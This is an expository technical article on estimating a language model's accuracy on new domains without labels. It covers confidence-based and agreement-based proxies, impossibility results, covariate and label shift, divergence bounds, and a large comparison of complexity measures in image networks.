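# Estimating a language model's accuracy on new domains without labels

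## The estimation problem and how success is measured

Label-free accuracy estimation is the task of predicting how often a trained model will answer correctly on data without marked correct answers. It matters to anyone who uses a language model on text unlike the text its developers tested it on. The obvious way to measure accuracy on such text is to have people mark the model's answers on a sample and count how many are correct. Label-free methods try to estimate that accuracy, or a quantity that correlates with it, from the model's weights, its internal activations, the probabilities it assigns to its answers, or its agreement with other models.

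Content moderation is a typical case. A developer takes RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) on tweets from Houston that people have labeled offensive or inoffensive. The developer then wants to run the classifier on thousands of tweets from Memphis, New York and a dozen other cities, where slang and topics differ, but has no labels for them. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, reproduced this situation with GeoOLID, a collection of more than 14,000 labeled tweets from 15 US cities. They trained on one city at a time, estimated the accuracy on the others without using the labels there, and then checked the estimates against those labels. Any test of a label-free method needs such hidden labels to compare the estimates with.

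In this example, Houston is the source domain, which is the data with known correct answers that the developer used to train or check the model. The other cities are target domains, which are new data where the developer wants to know the model's accuracy but doesn't have the correct answers. A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target domains in the inputs, the answers or the relation between inputs and answers. New slang changes the inputs, and a city whose users post more abuse changes the mix of answers. The relation between inputs and answers changes if a word that is an insult in one city is friendly in another.

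Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of target-domain inputs x₁ to xₙ for which the model's answer, f(xᵢ), matches the correct answer, yᵢ. The developer has the model and the inputs but not the correct answers. A label-free proxy is a quantity used to predict OOD accuracy without target-domain labels.

Accuracy on the source domain can be a poor guide to accuracy on a new one. For example, models trained on MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another, may learn the shortcut of answering yes whenever the words of the second sentence appear in order inside the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "the manager knew the athlete was lying" and "the manager knew the athlete", since the first does not imply the second. The test set HANS is designed to expose this shortcut, and a model that relies on it scores no better than chance there. In *Assessing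 Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) studied sets of models that had similar accuracy on MNLI but differed on HANS.

In the research proposal *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models*, Štefánik (2022) asked whether a language model's performance on out-of-distribution data can be estimated without annotated examples or expert feedback. The proposal compared two approaches. Evaluation on labelled target data measures accuracy directly, but the sample has to cover all the domains in which people will use the model, in the right proportions. Measures based on a model's "latent properties" avoid the labelling but are less precise: the best average rank correlation Štefánik could cite, from work on image networks, was 0.5. The studies behind such measures had mostly used small image networks trained from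 scratch, and none had tested the measures on large language models, which are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

### What each family of proxy needs

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether the test data is labelled, unlabelled or unavailable. It divides the methods for unlabelled data into those that use only the model's outputs on the target domain and those that also use training data or several models. The second group is less convenient but usually predicts better because it uses more information. The requirements of both groups, and of predictors trained on other tasks, are as follows.

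| Family of proxy | What it needs besides labels | Where labels come in |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of the weights | The weights only | None for the score; turning it into an accuracy takes other models with known accuracy |
| Properties of the outputs, such as average confidence | Unlabelled target inputs | None for the raw score; source domain if someone recalibrates it |
| Confidence compared with the source domain | Unlabelled target inputs | Source domain |
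| Agreement between models | Unlabelled target inputs and at least two models | Source domain, to train the models and often to convert agreement into accuracy |
| Trained accuracy predictors | Unlabelled target inputs, sometimes a pool of other models | Other tasks or domains |

Only the measures computed from a model's weights need no data. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 measures, 16 of which need no data. Such a measure gives one value per model, whatever the target domain, so the Houston classifier gets the same score for Memphis as for New York. It may help in choosing between classifiers, but not in choosing which city to use one in.

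For the other families, "unsupervised" or "label-free" almost always means that the target data has no labels, while the source data still does. For example, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), needs source labels to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier is right on 88% of the labelled source tweets, ATC finds the confidence level that 88% of those tweets exceed. Its accuracy estimate for a new city is the share of that city's tweets that exceed the same level. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten prediction methods, includes the need for source labels in its definition of the problem, which starts from a trained model, a labelled validation set and an unlabelled target set.

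Newer methods can rely on labels from datasets other than the target. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that wants to try a new model for turning questions into database queries but has no question-query pairs for its own database. The paper's "label-free" evaluator needs no labels from that database, but it must be trained on a pool of reference models, each with its true accuracy on many labelled datasets.

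The labels a method relies on can also come from the same question set it is predicting for. *Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a language model's accuracy on a question set from a consistency rate, which requires only the model's own outputs. The average error is about 3.0 percentage points, and the method is "fully label-free at prediction time". But the line that converts the rate into an accuracy comes from eleven other models whose true accuracy on the same question set is known. Anyone with the labels to score those eleven models could normally score the twelfth directly.

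*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) raises a different objection to the existing signals, which it groups into agreement, confidence and shifts in the distribution of predictions. They all rely on the model under evaluation, whose predictions the domain shift may have biased. The paper proposes using a general-purpose foundation model for additional evidence, which adds another requirement to the list.

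### Ranking models, estimating accuracy, flagging errors

Papers in this field often blur three jobs that call for different proxies and different tests.

A developer with several classifiers that are about equally good on the source tweets may want the one that will do best in Memphis. This requires ranking the models on one domain, where only their order matters. Singhal and colleagues study this task. ODP-Bench also tests it, partly because few methods output an accuracy. Most output a score on their own scale, which is enough to pick the best model in a set.

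A developer who uses one classifier in fifteen cities has to estimate its accuracy in each city, treating each as a separate domain. Garg and colleagues test this kind of estimate by holding the model fixed, changing the target dataset and comparing predicted with true accuracy. If the developer plans to switch the classifier off in any city where its accuracy falls below 80%, they need a numerical estimate for each one. Rammouz and colleagues aim only to rank domains by accuracy. A ranking of the cities would show the developer where the classifier is most likely to do badly.

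A moderation team that wants to send doubtful tweets to a human needs to flag individual wrong answers. Success at this is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A method can estimate accuracy exactly and still fail to flag wrong answers, or the reverse. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a slice, meaning a group of inputs such as one city or one benchmark. Giving every answer a score of 0.7 yields the slice's exact accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose half the answers on a slice are wrong, and each correct answer gets a score of 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98. The AUROC is 1, but the average score gives an estimated accuracy of 98.5% when the true accuracy is 50%.

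In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's output probabilities whether an answer is correct. They averaged its predictions over each benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy. The error in these estimates was almost unrelated to how well the probe separated right from wrong answers (R² below 0.1). They attribute this to noise in the predictions for single answers, which cancels in the average.

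Estimating accuracy from average confidence relies on calibration, which means that answers given with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. If a model is calibrated on the target domain, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. But as Garg and colleagues point out, a model calibrated on source data seldom stays calibrated on a new domain.

Many older measures estimate the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on fresh data from the same distribution. Yang and colleagues explain that even without a shift to a new domain, ranking models perfectly by this gap need not rank them correctly by test error. Suppose one model has a training error of 2% and a gap of 10 points, and another has a training error of 15% and a gap of 5 points. The second has the smaller gap but the larger test error, 20% against 12%.

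### What the numbers mean

A rank correlation ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items. Kendall's tau is easier to interpret than Spearman's rho. If c is the share of pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order and there are no ties, tau is 2c - 1. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that 75% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Spearman's rho is based on the differences between ranks and tends to be higher. For normally distributed data, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a rho of about 0.69.

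Singhal and colleagues report the share of model pairs ordered correctly. In one experiment, the training sentences with a positive label all contained both a grammatical feature, such as an irregular past-tense verb, and the word "the". In the target data the two did not always occur together, so a model's accuracy depended on which one it had learned to rely on. Ranking models by their accuracy on ten labelled target sentences ordered 90 to 95% of pairs correctly, depending on the feature, which corresponds to a tau of 0.8 to 0.9. Ranking them by confidence ordered 51 to 58% correctly, a tau of 0.16 at best. Ten labels worked so well partly because some of the models differed widely in accuracy.

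The same dependence on spread affects every correlation in this field. On GeoOLID, accuracy across cities has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best estimator of Rammouz and colleagues reached an average rho of 0.64. On Amazon product reviews, accuracies for 15 product categories cluster around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the best average rho was 0.39. When the true values are that close together, small errors can change their order. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Yu and colleagues note that some earlier papers correlated only models of the same architecture and mostly got values above 0.95, whereas a real pool of candidates usually mixes architectures. They also warn against R², the share of variance that a straight line explains, because it doesn't show whether the relationship is positive or negative. One method in their benchmark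 had an R² of 0.88 on a set of art images but ranked the models in nearly reverse order, with a rho of -0.91.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. If the true accuracies in three cities are 50, 60 and 70% and the estimates are 70, 80 and 90%, the correlation is perfect, but every estimate is 20 points too high. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, measures this error. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report a result close to this example for the model GPT-OSS 20B, where one version of their probe had a correlation of 0.94 with true accuracy but an MAE of 0.19. For the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the correlation was 0.99 with either of two training sets, but the MAE was 0.03 with one and 0.09 with the other.

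MAE can also make an uninformative estimator look good. Guessing 70% for every Amazon category would miss by at most 1.5 points on average, but it wouldn't show which category is worst. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) includes a guess of this kind among its baselines. For OPT-6.7B on the subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the baseline's MAE was 3.5 points, slightly lower than the best trained predictor's 3.8.

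### What an estimate is worth in labels

It is more informative to compare an estimator with labelling a small random sample of the target domain. If the true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n random labelled inputs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 - p)/n). For a normally distributed error, the MAE is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so the MAE from n labels is about 0.8 × √(p(1 - p)/n). An estimator with a given MAE is therefore about as accurate as labelling 0.64 × p(1 - p)/MAE² random inputs.

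At a true accuracy of 0.6, an estimator with an MAE of 0.09 is about as accurate as measuring accuracy on 19 labeled examples, and one with an MAE of 0.03 is about as accurate as using 170. Cutting the error to a third multiplies the equivalent number of labels by nine, so a few points of MAE matter a lot.

Fu and colleagues measured the error of small labelled samples on collections of multiple-choice datasets, which allows a check on the formula.

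| Model | Average accuracy | Labels per dataset | Measured MAE, in points | MAE from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 50% | 8 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 39% | 32 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| OPT-13B | 34% | 128 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

The formula gives a slightly high value, at least in part because it uses the average accuracy, while accuracy varies across datasets and p(1 - p) shrinks as p moves away from one half.

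The effort needed to collect 19 labels depends on the task. Labelling 19 tweets takes a few minutes, but for the company with its own database, Pham and colleagues expect a labelled set to require domain experts and weeks of work. The number of labels also grows with the number of domains. Fifteen cities at 19 labels each require 285, and traffic that keeps changing requires new labels repeatedly.

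However, the likely error of a random labeled sample depends only on n and p, whatever the domain, which is an advantage that the MAE does not show. A proxy's MAE is measured on domains that had labels, and it carries over to a new domain only if the new shift resembles the old ones. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case.

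## What theory says unlabelled data can determine

Garg and colleagues derived their impossibility result for a developer with unlimited data, who knows exactly the distribution pₛ(x, y) of inputs and correct answers in the source domain and the distribution pₜ(x) of inputs in the target domain. Let pₜ(y|x) be the probability that y is the correct answer to a target input x. Target accuracy is "identifiable" when only one value of it is compatible with what the developer knows. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if pₛ(x, y) and pₜ(x) leave only one possible pₜ(y|x).

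One direction of the proof is simple, because a developer who knows pₜ(y|x) can compute the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two different relations between input and answer both fit the source data and the target inputs in a yes-or-no task. Wherever the two relations differ, a classifier could give the answer that is more probable under the first than under the second. Its accuracy would then be higher if the first relation were the true one. Any estimate computed from the source data and target inputs would be the same in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

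Therefore, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues add that estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for the target domain, since both require pₜ(y|x).

This proof also applies to methods that look inside the model. The model's weights, hidden states and confidence depend only on the model and the inputs, so they are the same in both cases. A pretrained language model may be a partial exception, because its pretraining text can contain information about the target domain that the source data lacks. A developer who relies on this has to assume that the model learned the information and the chosen proxy reflects it.

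More unlabelled inputs don't help either. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that return a set of plausible answers. Each class has its own threshold, chosen so that the set includes the correct answer for, say, 90% of the inputs in that class. They constructed pairs of target domains that have identical inputs but need different thresholds. Without target labels, sets that include the correct answer often enough in both domains have to be needlessly large in one of them. Finding every threshold to within ε takes a number of target labels per class proportional to log(K)/ε², where K is the number of classes.

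### Covariate shift and label shift

Two common assumptions are each strong enough to make accuracy identifiable. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so pₜ(y|x) = pₛ(y|x). Under label shift, the mix of answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same, so pₜ(x|y) = pₛ(x|y). In either case the developer can use importance reweighting, which means giving more weight to the labelled source examples that are more common in the target domain:

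- Accuracy under covariate shift = source average of [pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)] × [1 if f(x) = y, otherwise 0]
- Accuracy under label shift = source average of [pₜ(y)/pₛ(y)] × [1 if f(x) = y, otherwise 0]

The second formula requires the mix of answers in the target domain, which the developer can't see. But under label shift, the developer can work out which mix would produce the observed target inputs. The solution is unique as long as no answer's inputs are distributed like a blend of the other answers' inputs.

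The two assumptions can give very different results from the same data. Suppose type a tweets contain a certain slang word and type b tweets do not. The two types are equally common in Houston, where 80% of a and 20% of b are offensive. In Memphis, 70% of tweets are type a. A classifier that labels every tweet offensive is 50% accurate in Houston, and the developer wants to know its accuracy in Memphis.

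Under covariate shift, people in Memphis use the word more often, but tweets with the word are as likely to be offensive as they were in Houston, and so are tweets without it. The accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Under label shift, Memphis has more offensive tweets, but the word still appears in 80% of offensive tweets and 20% of inoffensive ones, as it did in Houston. If q is the offensive share in Memphis, then 0.8q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.7, so q is 5/6 and the accuracy is 83%.

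| Per 100 tweets in Memphis | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Has the word, offensive | 56 | 66.7 |
| Has the word, inoffensive | 14 | 3.3 |
| Lacks the word, offensive | 6 | 16.7 |
| Lacks the word, inoffensive | 24 | 13.3 |
| Accuracy of "always offensive" | 62% | 83% |
| Accuracy of "offensive if it has the word" | 80% | 80% |

With no assumption, the accuracy of the crude classifier could be anything from 0%, if no tweet in Memphis is offensive, to 100%, if all of them are. The accuracy of some classifiers depends less on which assumption holds. In the last row of the table, a rule that looks for the word scores 80% under both assumptions, so its developer wouldn't need to know which one is true. Proposition 1, however, is about methods that have to work for any classifier.

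Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If 90% of tweets in Memphis contained the word, no mix of Houston's offensive and inoffensive tweets could produce that share, since the word appears in at most 80% of either kind. But a share of 70% would fit both label shift and covariate shift, and covariate shift fits any share. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that covariate shift "cannot be verified statistically". *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that the type of shift is, in general, difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. A real shift can also be a mixture of the two, or neither.

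Even when covariate shift holds, reweighting works only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source domain, a condition called overlap. If a slang word never appeared in Houston, there is no source example to reweight. Inputs that do occur in the source domain may still be missing from a finite sample. In work on training classifiers for a new domain, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift alone does not guarantee success. They also found pairs of tasks that the developer cannot tell apart, in which reweighting greatly improves the classifier for one task and badly damages it for the other. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit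 as the number of possible inputs grows.

Entire tweets rarely repeat, so in practice developers reweight by some summary of the input. Garg and colleagues tested reweighting by the classifier's confidence. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the MAE was 2.3 points on Amazon reviews but 10.8 points on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Labelling about 14 random comments would give an estimate at least as accurate as the one for CivilComments. On four image datasets, the MAE was 11 to 17 points when the target domain had the same subtypes of object as the source, and 22 to 32 points when its subtypes were new.

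### Bounds based on the distance between domains

A developer who can't identify the accuracy might settle for an upper limit on the error. The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce. For any two of them, compare how often they disagree in the source domain with how often they disagree in the target domain. The HΔH-divergence, d, is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H. Measuring it requires no labels. Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound for any classifier h in H is:

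target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it. The target error of h can't exceed the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain, which can't exceed the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

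In the tweet example, let H contain four rules: always offensive, never offensive, offensive if the word appears, and offensive if it doesn't. The largest difference in disagreement is the change in the share of tweets with the word, from 50% to 70%, so d/2 is 0.2. The best single rule is "offensive if the word appears", which has an error of 0.2 in each city under either covariate or label shift, so λ is 0.4. For "always offensive", the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The rule's true error is 0.38 under covariate shift and 0.17 under label shift.

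The developer couldn't calculate λ, because it depends on target labels. Leaving it out gives 0.7, which is too low if no tweet in Memphis is offensive and the true error is 1. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their test on Amazon reviews, reasoning that one good sentiment classifier probably exists for all products.

Deep networks make the other terms worse. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that d/2 reaches its maximum of 1 whenever some pair of classifiers in H always agrees on one domain and always disagrees on the other. A flexible class of networks can easily contain such a pair, even if the classifier the developer trained works well on both domains. Computing d exactly is also intractable for neural networks, and Breitholtz and Johansson point out that approximations give a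 lower limit on d, while the bound needs an upper limit.

The sampling term depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With VC dimension D and m unlabelled inputs from each domain, the term is about 4√(2D ln(2m)/m). Ben-David and colleagues used simple linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, which gives a sampling term of about 9. They acknowledged that they had far too little data to get meaningful numbers. For deep networks, the VC dimension grows faster than the number of weights, and a network can have hundreds of millions of weights.

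Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds included a term that the developer can't estimate even under covariate shift with overlap. They then adapted four bounds to neural networks and computed them for handwritten digits and X-rays, where both assumptions held. All four were above 1. Some became tight when the researchers measured how far training moved the weights from those of a partly trained network. The tightest bound that a developer could estimate used importance reweighting, so it still relied on covariate shift and overlap.

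Even if the bound is useless, the distance could still be used to rank domains without labels. In Ben-David and colleagues' test on reviews, an approximate distance correlated well with the loss from training on one product type and testing on another. Later results for language models are weaker. *UDALM* (2021) compared four ways of training the language model BERT and found no correlation between the distance and performance on the target domain. The method with the lowest target error barely reduced the distance.

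*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) covered seven language tasks and measured the distance between domains by the difference in their word frequencies. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between this distance and the drop in performance from source to target was 0.43 for sentiment analysis but only 0.02 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For large language models given a few source examples in the prompt, the correlation was within 0.04 of zero on five tasks and never above 0.20. The fine-tuned models' target performance was only weakly related to their source performance. On five of the seven tasks, it was much more closely related to how well a model trained on the target domain performs there, which can't be measured without target labels.

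Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a tighter bound that is specific to the classifier in use. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The bound is the first classifier's source error plus the two classifiers' disagreement rate on the target, minus their disagreement rate on the source. Apart from sampling error, it holds if the first classifier's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. For the "always offensive" classifier, the best critic among the four rules is "offensive if the word is absent". It disagrees on 70% of tweets in Memphis and 50% in Houston, so the bound is 0.5 + 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.7. This bound is valid under both covariate and label shift, but not if every tweet in Memphis is inoffensive.

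On eleven image benchmarks, the bound was at least as high as the true error in 99% of cases, but it differed from the true error by 15 points on average. ATC, the threshold method from Garg and colleagues, was off by only 6.7 points on average but overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make the two domains hard to tell apart, because this training also prevents the critic from disagreeing on one domain and not the other. The bound also depends on finding a good critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the existing training objectives can fail to find the critic that disagrees most, which can make the bound too low, and proposed an objective that avoids this flaw.

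### Shifts that the text does not show

Reweighting by a summary of the text assumes that the summary contains everything relevant that changed between the domains. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) study violations of this assumption in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. Some relevant facts are outside the text, such as who wrote a tweet or who labelled it. Others are in the text but are lost when a model turns it into numbers. If such facts differ between Houston and Memphis, reweighting by the model's representation gives a biased estimate, and more data won't correct it.

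Lin and colleagues start from a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the loss (a measure of the size of the first model's errors). If nothing relevant is missing, the estimate is correct as long as either the weights or the predictions are correct. They then adapt a result from causal inference to limit the bias from omitted variables:

|estimated loss - true loss| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

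| Term | Meaning | Can the developer measure it without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error in predicting the loss from the representation | Yes |
| ν | Size of the weights (root mean square), which grows as the domains diverge | Yes |
| C_Y | How much of the remaining error in predicting the loss the omitted variables would explain | No |
| C_D | How much the omitted variables would add to the variation in the weights | No |
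| ρ | How closely these two effects are related | No |

In the tweet example, suppose the developer assumes covariate shift and estimates an error of 38% for "always offensive", but the shift is actually label shift and the error is 17%. Here σ is 0.4 and ν is about 1.08, so the bound covers the 21-point gap only if the developer sets the product of the three unknown terms to at least 0.5. The developer can't tell from the tweets whether to choose 0.5 or 0.1. Lin and colleagues suggest finding a plausible value by hiding some known features and measuring how much worse the estimate gets. This assumes that the unknown variables matter about as much as the hidden features.

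The bound was tested on GPT-4.1. The source domain was the MATH dataset of competition problems, and the target domains were two altered versions from MATH-Perturb. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, while the other changes the reasoning needed. The standard doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the harder one. The worst-case estimate matched the true performance at some assumed strength of the omitted variables. This is weak evidence for the method, because the worst-case estimate gets steadily more pessimistic as the assumed strength increases, so it has to equal the true value at some point. Finding that strength also required target labels.

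Lin and colleagues calculated the weights using representations from several models. Most of the representations showed almost no difference between MATH and the harder version, with values of ν² close to 1, but GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger difference. A developer using a weaker representation could conclude that the domains were nearly the same because the representation had lost what distinguished them.

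Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. The models performed best on the target domain when the product of the unknown terms was set to about 0.8 for sentences labelled by emotion, but only 0.06 for hate speech, where the source was Reddit and the target was the social network Gab. Larger values eventually made performance worse. A setting that suits one shift may therefore be more than ten times too large or too small for another.

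### What each family of proxy assumes

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that people who use an estimator because it worked in past experiments are assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for future shifts. For the main families of proxy, the assumptions are:

- Measures of the weights can rank models only if the properties that went with high accuracy in earlier comparisons also go with high accuracy in the target domain.
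- Average confidence equals accuracy only if the model's overconfidence on some target inputs cancels its underconfidence on others, as it does when the model is calibrated there.
- ATC is correct only if the wrong answers above its confidence threshold are as numerous in the target domain as the correct answers below it.
- Agreement between models predicts accuracy only if the shift doesn't lead the models to make many more of the same mistakes together.
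- Measures based on gradients or retraining work only if errors in the target domain affect the gradients or the retrained model in the same way as errors in the domains used to check the method.
- Measures based on hidden states or circuits work only if the internal patterns that accompany correct answers in the source domain also accompany them in the target domain.
- Accuracy predictors trained on other tasks work only if the relation they learned between a model's signals and its accuracy also holds for the new task.
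- Output entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next word, gives the right accuracy only if the same pattern of uncertainty means the same chance of being correct on new questions as on the labelled ones.

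## Large studies of complexity measures in image networks

The largest tests of whether a trained network's own properties can predict its performance used image classifiers, and they addressed an easier problem than predicting accuracy on a new domain. The aim was to use complexity measures to predict the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data from the same distribution. A complexity measure is a number that should be lower for networks with a smaller gap. It can be calculated from the network's weights, its training data and the course of its training, but not from held-out data. The idea comes from learning theory. A network flexible enough to fit any set of answers would have fitted the training data even if the answers had been random, so fitting that data is weak evidence that it will be right on new inputs.

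Norms need only the weights, but sharpness and gradient noise also need the labelled training data, so their labels come from the source domain.

### A norm, a sharpness measure and gradient noise

The simplest norm is the parameter norm, the sum of the squares of all the weights. A network with two weights, 3 and -4, has a parameter norm of 9 + 16 = 25. Large weights let a small change in the input cause a large change in the output, so a network with small weights should be smoother and have a smaller gap. Other norms account for how the layers combine. The main part of the spectral bound is found by taking the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, squaring it, and multiplying the results across layers. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1.

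Sharpness depends on how far the weights can move before training error rises. In the "magnitude-aware" version, each weight wᵢ may change by at most a fraction α of its own size. Sharpness is 1/α² for the largest α at which even the most harmful combination of such changes leaves the training error at 10% or less. If that α is 5%, the sharpness is 1/0.05² = 400, and if it is 1%, the sharpness is 10,000. The search for this α tries different values and, for each one, adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the loss fastest. A network that works only with very precise weights should generalise worse, because a slightly different training set would have produced slightly different weights.

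PAC-Bayes measures are similar to sharpness, but they use random changes to the weights instead of the most harmful ones. They are named after theorems that bound the average error of a randomly perturbed network.

Gradient noise is the variance of the loss gradients for individual examples across the training data. The gradient for one example measures how the loss on that example changes as the weights change. Suppose a network has one weight and two training examples. If the gradients are 2 and -2, they average zero, so training has settled, but the variance is 4 because a small change in the weight would sharply raise the loss on one example and sharply lower it on the other. If the gradients are 0.1 and -0.1, the average is also zero, but the variance is only 0.01.

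### A comparison of more than 10,000 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared about 40 complexity measures. They varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings that a developer chooses before training:

- batch size, the number of images used for each update of the weights
- dropout, the share of units switched off at random during training
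- learning rate, the size of the updates
- depth, the number of blocks of layers
- width, the number of units per layer
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights
- optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into updates

Three values for each give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The researchers trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, for every combination on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training more than 10,000 networks in total.

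Training stopped when the loss on the training data fell to 0.01. If it had stopped after a fixed number of steps instead, some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test accuracy. The networks in the comparison got more than 99% of their training images right, so the gap was almost equal to the test error, and ranking them by gap was nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy on new images.

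The first score for each measure was Kendall's tau between the measure and the gap, over all pairs of networks. A measure can get a high tau trivially. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this study, so a measure that reflected only depth, and was otherwise random, would get a tau of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a controlled score, Psi. For each of the seven hyperparameters, they computed tau over three networks that differed only in that hyperparameter, then averaged the result over all 729 combinations of the other six. Psi is the mean of these seven averages. The depth-only measure gets a Psi of 0.11.

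| Measure | CIFAR-10, tau | CIFAR-10, Psi | SVHN, tau | SVHN, Psi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | -0.175 | -0.154 | -0.193 | -0.150 |
| Spectral bound | -0.537 | -0.434 | -0.616 | -0.329 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.375 | 0.123 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.059 | 0.131 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound | 0.410 | 0.284 | 0.639 | 0.334 |
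| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.517 |
| True gap with noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.685 | 0.343 |
| True gap with noise of 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.516 | 0.201 |

Networks with a lower spectral bound had larger gaps, the opposite of what the bound should show, and on CIFAR-10 this was true for each of the seven hyperparameters. Reversing the bound's ranking would give a tau of 0.537, higher than that of sharpness, but most of the information in the ranking is about depth. More dropout usually shrinks the gap, but it also made the weights larger, so the norms ranked the networks in the wrong order.

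Gradient noise had a positive correlation for every hyperparameter on CIFAR-10, a result Jiang and colleagues believed was new. On SVHN, its tau was close to zero.

Magnitude-aware sharpness was the most consistent measure, with almost the same Psi on both datasets. It worked well for depth (0.824) and learning rate (0.762) but poorly for dropout (0.148). The rule of thumb that more dropout means a smaller gap scored 0.969, so a developer who knew the dropout rates could rank networks that differed in dropout much better without the measure. The result also depended on when training stopped. When the researchers stopped at a loss of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the Psi of sharpness fell from 0.516 to 0.256, below the path norm's 0.345.

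To show what a good score would be, Jiang and colleagues included an oracle measure equal to each network's true gap plus random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 (2 percentage points), the oracle's Psi on CIFAR-10 was only 0.487, because many networks had gaps so similar that an error of 2 points could reverse their order. A Psi of 1 is therefore not a realistic ceiling, and 0.516 is a better score than it first appears.

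Sharpness compares less well over all pairs of networks, where its tau was far below that of the same oracle and only slightly above that of an oracle with 5 points of noise. For a network that is 80% accurate, 64 random labelled test images would give an accuracy estimate with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the same images could be used for all 2,187 networks.

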